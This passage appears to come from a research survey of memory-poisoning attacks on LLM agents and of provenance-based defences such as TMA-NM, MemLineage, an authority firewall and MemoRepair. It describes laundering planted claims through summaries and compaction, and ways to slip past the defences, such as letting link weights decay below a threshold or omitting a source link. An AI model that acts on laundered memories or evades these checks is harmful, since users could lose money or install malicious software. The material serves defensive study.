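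Compaction can also make an attacker's text look like the user's. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the model-written summary into the conversation as a user message. This undermines defences that read the user's request to decide what the agent may do. In one test, the user had named an account for the rent, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as fact. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker in 91% of cases with one permission generator and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed one.

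Fei and colleagues address this by authenticating each user message when it arrives and preserving it word for word through compaction. The agent still works from the summary, but the permission system receives only the user's messages. No attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked test episodes.

### Louck's theorem

Karunanidhi tested trust ranking on the assumption that an attacker can't raise a planted record's trust level, but cites Louck's work as an argument that this assumption "is not free". *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to raise a record's trust level without approval from the user or a trusted source. The agent can summarize the untrusted text, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several records that appear to confirm one another.

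Louck calls a defence malleable if any of these can increase a record's authority, and used a computer to check three claims in a small model of agent memory:

- A defence is malleable if it judges a record by its content, or by a link to its source that rewriting can erase. The computer found a three-step attack: save untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
- If the system doesn't fix the origin when it writes a record, an attacker can break the security rule.
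- The rule holds if the system fixes the origin at writing and passes it on to everything derived from the record. An untrusted value can then trigger a consequential action, such as a payment, only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and the safe design held in all 3,270 reachable states. Louck also gives an argument for larger systems, part of it checked by computer and part by hand.

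The guarantee assumes that the system identifies every incoming channel correctly, that an attacker can't fake the user's approval, and that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two of the trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

The formal model also assumes that paraphrasing changes a record's text but leaves its origin in place. When a real agent paraphrases, it writes a new note, and the software has to work out which parts of a long context the note came from. Louck acknowledges that tracing individual values through a model needs further work, and that one of the paper's studies used text matching that an attacker could evade. The theorem therefore specifies what a record of origin has to achieve, but much of the problem of keeping one remains unsolved.

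Louck built a defence on these principles, TMA-NM, and tested it with eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Links between records and their sources | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, and each check took about a millionth of a second. But few people could find two trusted sources for the download address of a small mapping library, so the user would have to approve it. In the SAFE-Mem tests, TMA-NM lost most of what users had asked the agent to remember.

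### MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) gives each memory record a cryptographic signature from its writer and a list of its parents, the earlier records that influenced it. An append-only log makes it hard to alter or delete a record unnoticed. The list of parents is meant to expose the laundered note about the mirror, which a signature alone wouldn't do because the agent really did write the note.

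Each link has a weight w from 0 to 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new record. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external content, so a higher number is worse. A record c takes the worst level among its strong parents:

level(c) = highest level(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The threshold τ determines which links count. Suppose the note about the map project drew on the user's instructions (level 0, weight 0.6) and the false documentation page (level 3, weight 0.8). With τ = 0.3, both links count and the note gets level 3. The agent can still recall the note, but before a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code, a gate checks the memories that led to it. The gate can block the action, ask the user, or replace the suspect value with one from a trusted record.

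In the main test, which used scripted attacks and no language model, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack and MemLineage stopped all three. The tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex sent an unauthorized email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In six AgentDojo banking tests with an agent set up to trust tool output, every attack succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when the gate only refused, and four when the gate could substitute a trusted value, though the benchmark supplied those values.

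Signing and saving a record took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved records took about 0.7. Assigning the weights can take much longer. The simplest method gives every record in the context a weight of 1, which takes almost no time. A more selective method uses a second model to estimate each parent's influence, which adds a model call to every write.

That estimate can also lose the source. Suppose the agent rewrites a planted claim five times, and the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the weight before it. The weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. If τ = 0.3, the fifth link is too weak to count. MemLineage treats a record with no strong parent as trusted, so the planted claim now has the highest trust level. The same happens if the agent leaves the web page off the list of parents.

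Ouyang and Hou offer stricter settings, including one that refuses sensitive actions based on records with no parent records. That setting also blocked an email the user had directly asked the agent to remember. Louck tested a similar rule, which refused actions whenever the history was unclear, in a reconstruction of this kind of defence. The rule cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, and it blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history.

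### A summary with no more authority than its sources

The firewall that Xu and colleagues published in July 2026 applies what they call non-amplification. A claim in memory can have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

authority(claim) ≤ lowest authority among its sources

The rule applies to each claim separately. If one note contains the user's chosen folder and the web page's mirror address, the folder keeps the user's authority, but the address has only the authority of external content. Only an event recorded by the software, such as the user confirming that address for that purpose, can raise the address's authority. The words "confirmed by the user" in the note itself have no effect.

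How much authority an action needs depends on its risk:

| Action | Lowest authority that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External content |
| Opening a saved workflow or account | The user's history |
| Sending, deleting, buying or changing a password | The user's explicit confirmation |

When the agent proposes an action, the firewall matches the action's details, such as an account or web address, to the stored records. If several records match, the firewall bases its decision on the least trusted one. This check doesn't use a language model, and it added 0.15 milliseconds on average in one test.

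Attacks succeeded in 93% of 30 invented cases and 49% of 96 cases adapted from AgentDojo when the largest of the six models wrote the memories. The firewall stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action in the test. It did the same on 3,680 web pages, where a filter for prompt injections let 61% of attacks through. But in these tests, only the legitimate risky actions had a recorded confirmation, so any gate that checks for confirmation will separate them perfectly from the malicious ones. The tests therefore mainly show that the confirmation record survives summarizing. They don't measure how often real users would be asked for approval, or how often they would approve a false address.

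Labels in a memory's text were a poor substitute for the gate. In two sets of invented cases, attacks still succeeded 97% and 100% of the time when memories described their sources in words but nothing enforced those descriptions.

The firewall depends on accurate records. When Xu and colleagues removed the source from 20% of records, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of legitimate actions. Forging 10% of confirmations let 9% of attacks through, and labelling 10% of risky actions as harmless let 11% through.

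### Correct labels on false claims

Even a perfect record of origin can't distinguish the false mirror from the genuine Python requirement, since both came from the same page. A memory labeled as trusted can also be wrong, because users misremember things and internal documents go out of date.

Fei and colleagues proved a related limit for any system that sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it:

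approval rate for genuine records − approval rate for forged records ≤ d

The number d measures how well anyone could distinguish genuine records from forged ones by their text, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If d is 0.1 and a system approves 95% of genuine payment notices, it must approve at least 85% of forged ones. A better summary or detector can't lower that minimum. Commands are easier to catch because ordinary records rarely contain them. This fits the finding that advanced models usually flagged injected commands in their summaries but seldom flagged injected data.

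Authenticating the user's messages helps only with details the user has given. If the user asks the agent to install the library "from the official mirror", the agent still has to get the address from a document, and the system has to authenticate that document's publisher.

All three memory defences focus on actions, so they could still let the agent recommend the false mirror to the user, as SAFE-Mem could. Louck reports that false memories still biased answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, and treats this as outside the guarantee. TMA-NM is supposed to show the source alongside such an answer, but the user still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

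Untrusted labels can also spread until they are of little use. Suppose 10% of an agent's records are untrusted, and each new note draws on five records picked at random. The chance that all five are trusted is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of the new notes inherit the untrusted label. If each note in the next round draws on five of those notes, 93% inherit it. Real notes don't draw on random records, but an agent that constantly summarizes its own summaries could soon have few trusted conclusions left.

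Tracking each value separately slows the spread of distrust. Ouyang and Hou built 13 cases in which the context for a sensitive action contained untrusted material. A rule that distrusted the entire context blocked all 13 actions. Checking each value separately still blocked every value the attacker had supplied, but let the agent complete nine of the actions the user wanted. The agent could not complete the other four because it had no trusted value to use.

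### Removing everything that came from a planted record

Once somebody discovers that the mirror is false, deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied the address into a summary, a project file and a skill for setting up maps. *SkillJack*, a study described in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), found that 80.0% of attacks working through a skill continued after the original poisoned records were deleted.

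Existing memory systems rarely track these copies. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six systems by deleting, correcting or replacing source records. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records remained available to the agent. After deletions in one benchmark, 74.6% remained available in Mem0 and 72.1% in A-MEM.

The paper's own method, MemoRepair, first withdraws everything derived from the bad record. It then tries to rebuild the useful parts from sources that are still valid, and returns them to use only if they pass a check. If the system has a complete record of which memories were derived from which, no affected record stays in use. But after deletions in the same benchmark, MemoRepair restored only 22.4% of the derived records that were candidates for repair, so most of that work was lost. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more, 24.6%.

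A single missing link between a memory and its source can hide every later memory derived from it, so even small gaps matter a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a system which condenses its memories without recording their sources has already destroyed the links it would need.

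A less complete tree can be enough if it has the right links. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, studied ordinary factual errors in an assistant's memory and found that only about a quarter of the derived conclusions needed repair. For example, "the library can be downloaded" may still be true if a record about a mirror site is wrong but the main server works. They asked a language model to record only the sources that mattered to each conclusion. In the longest chains, these links led to about half of all derived records but at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

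These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who removed links at random and counted every derived record, whether or not it was wrong. But Chae and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to hide a source. An attacker who got the model to leave out the one link to a malicious page could defeat the repair.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which traces what depends on a faulty memory, keeps any derived work that also has an unaffected source, and redoes only the steps needed for a correct answer. In 150 test cases, this corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model directed the repair. But the error came back more often, in 26.6% of cases compared with 12.1% for the language model.

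One reason may be that the method keeps a record if a single source is unaffected, even if that source supports only part of the record. A set-up procedure that combined the user's folder with the false mirror could therefore survive. Wang and colleagues also assume that something else has already identified the faulty memory, but content filters are unlikely to catch a plausible lie. *memorywire* (2026) describes PurgeBench, a test of recovery from 30 planted records. The detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036 on this test, close to the zero given for doing nothing.

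Repairing the memory also doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. If the agent installed software from the false mirror, deleting every trace of the address from its memory wouldn't remove that software from the user's computer.
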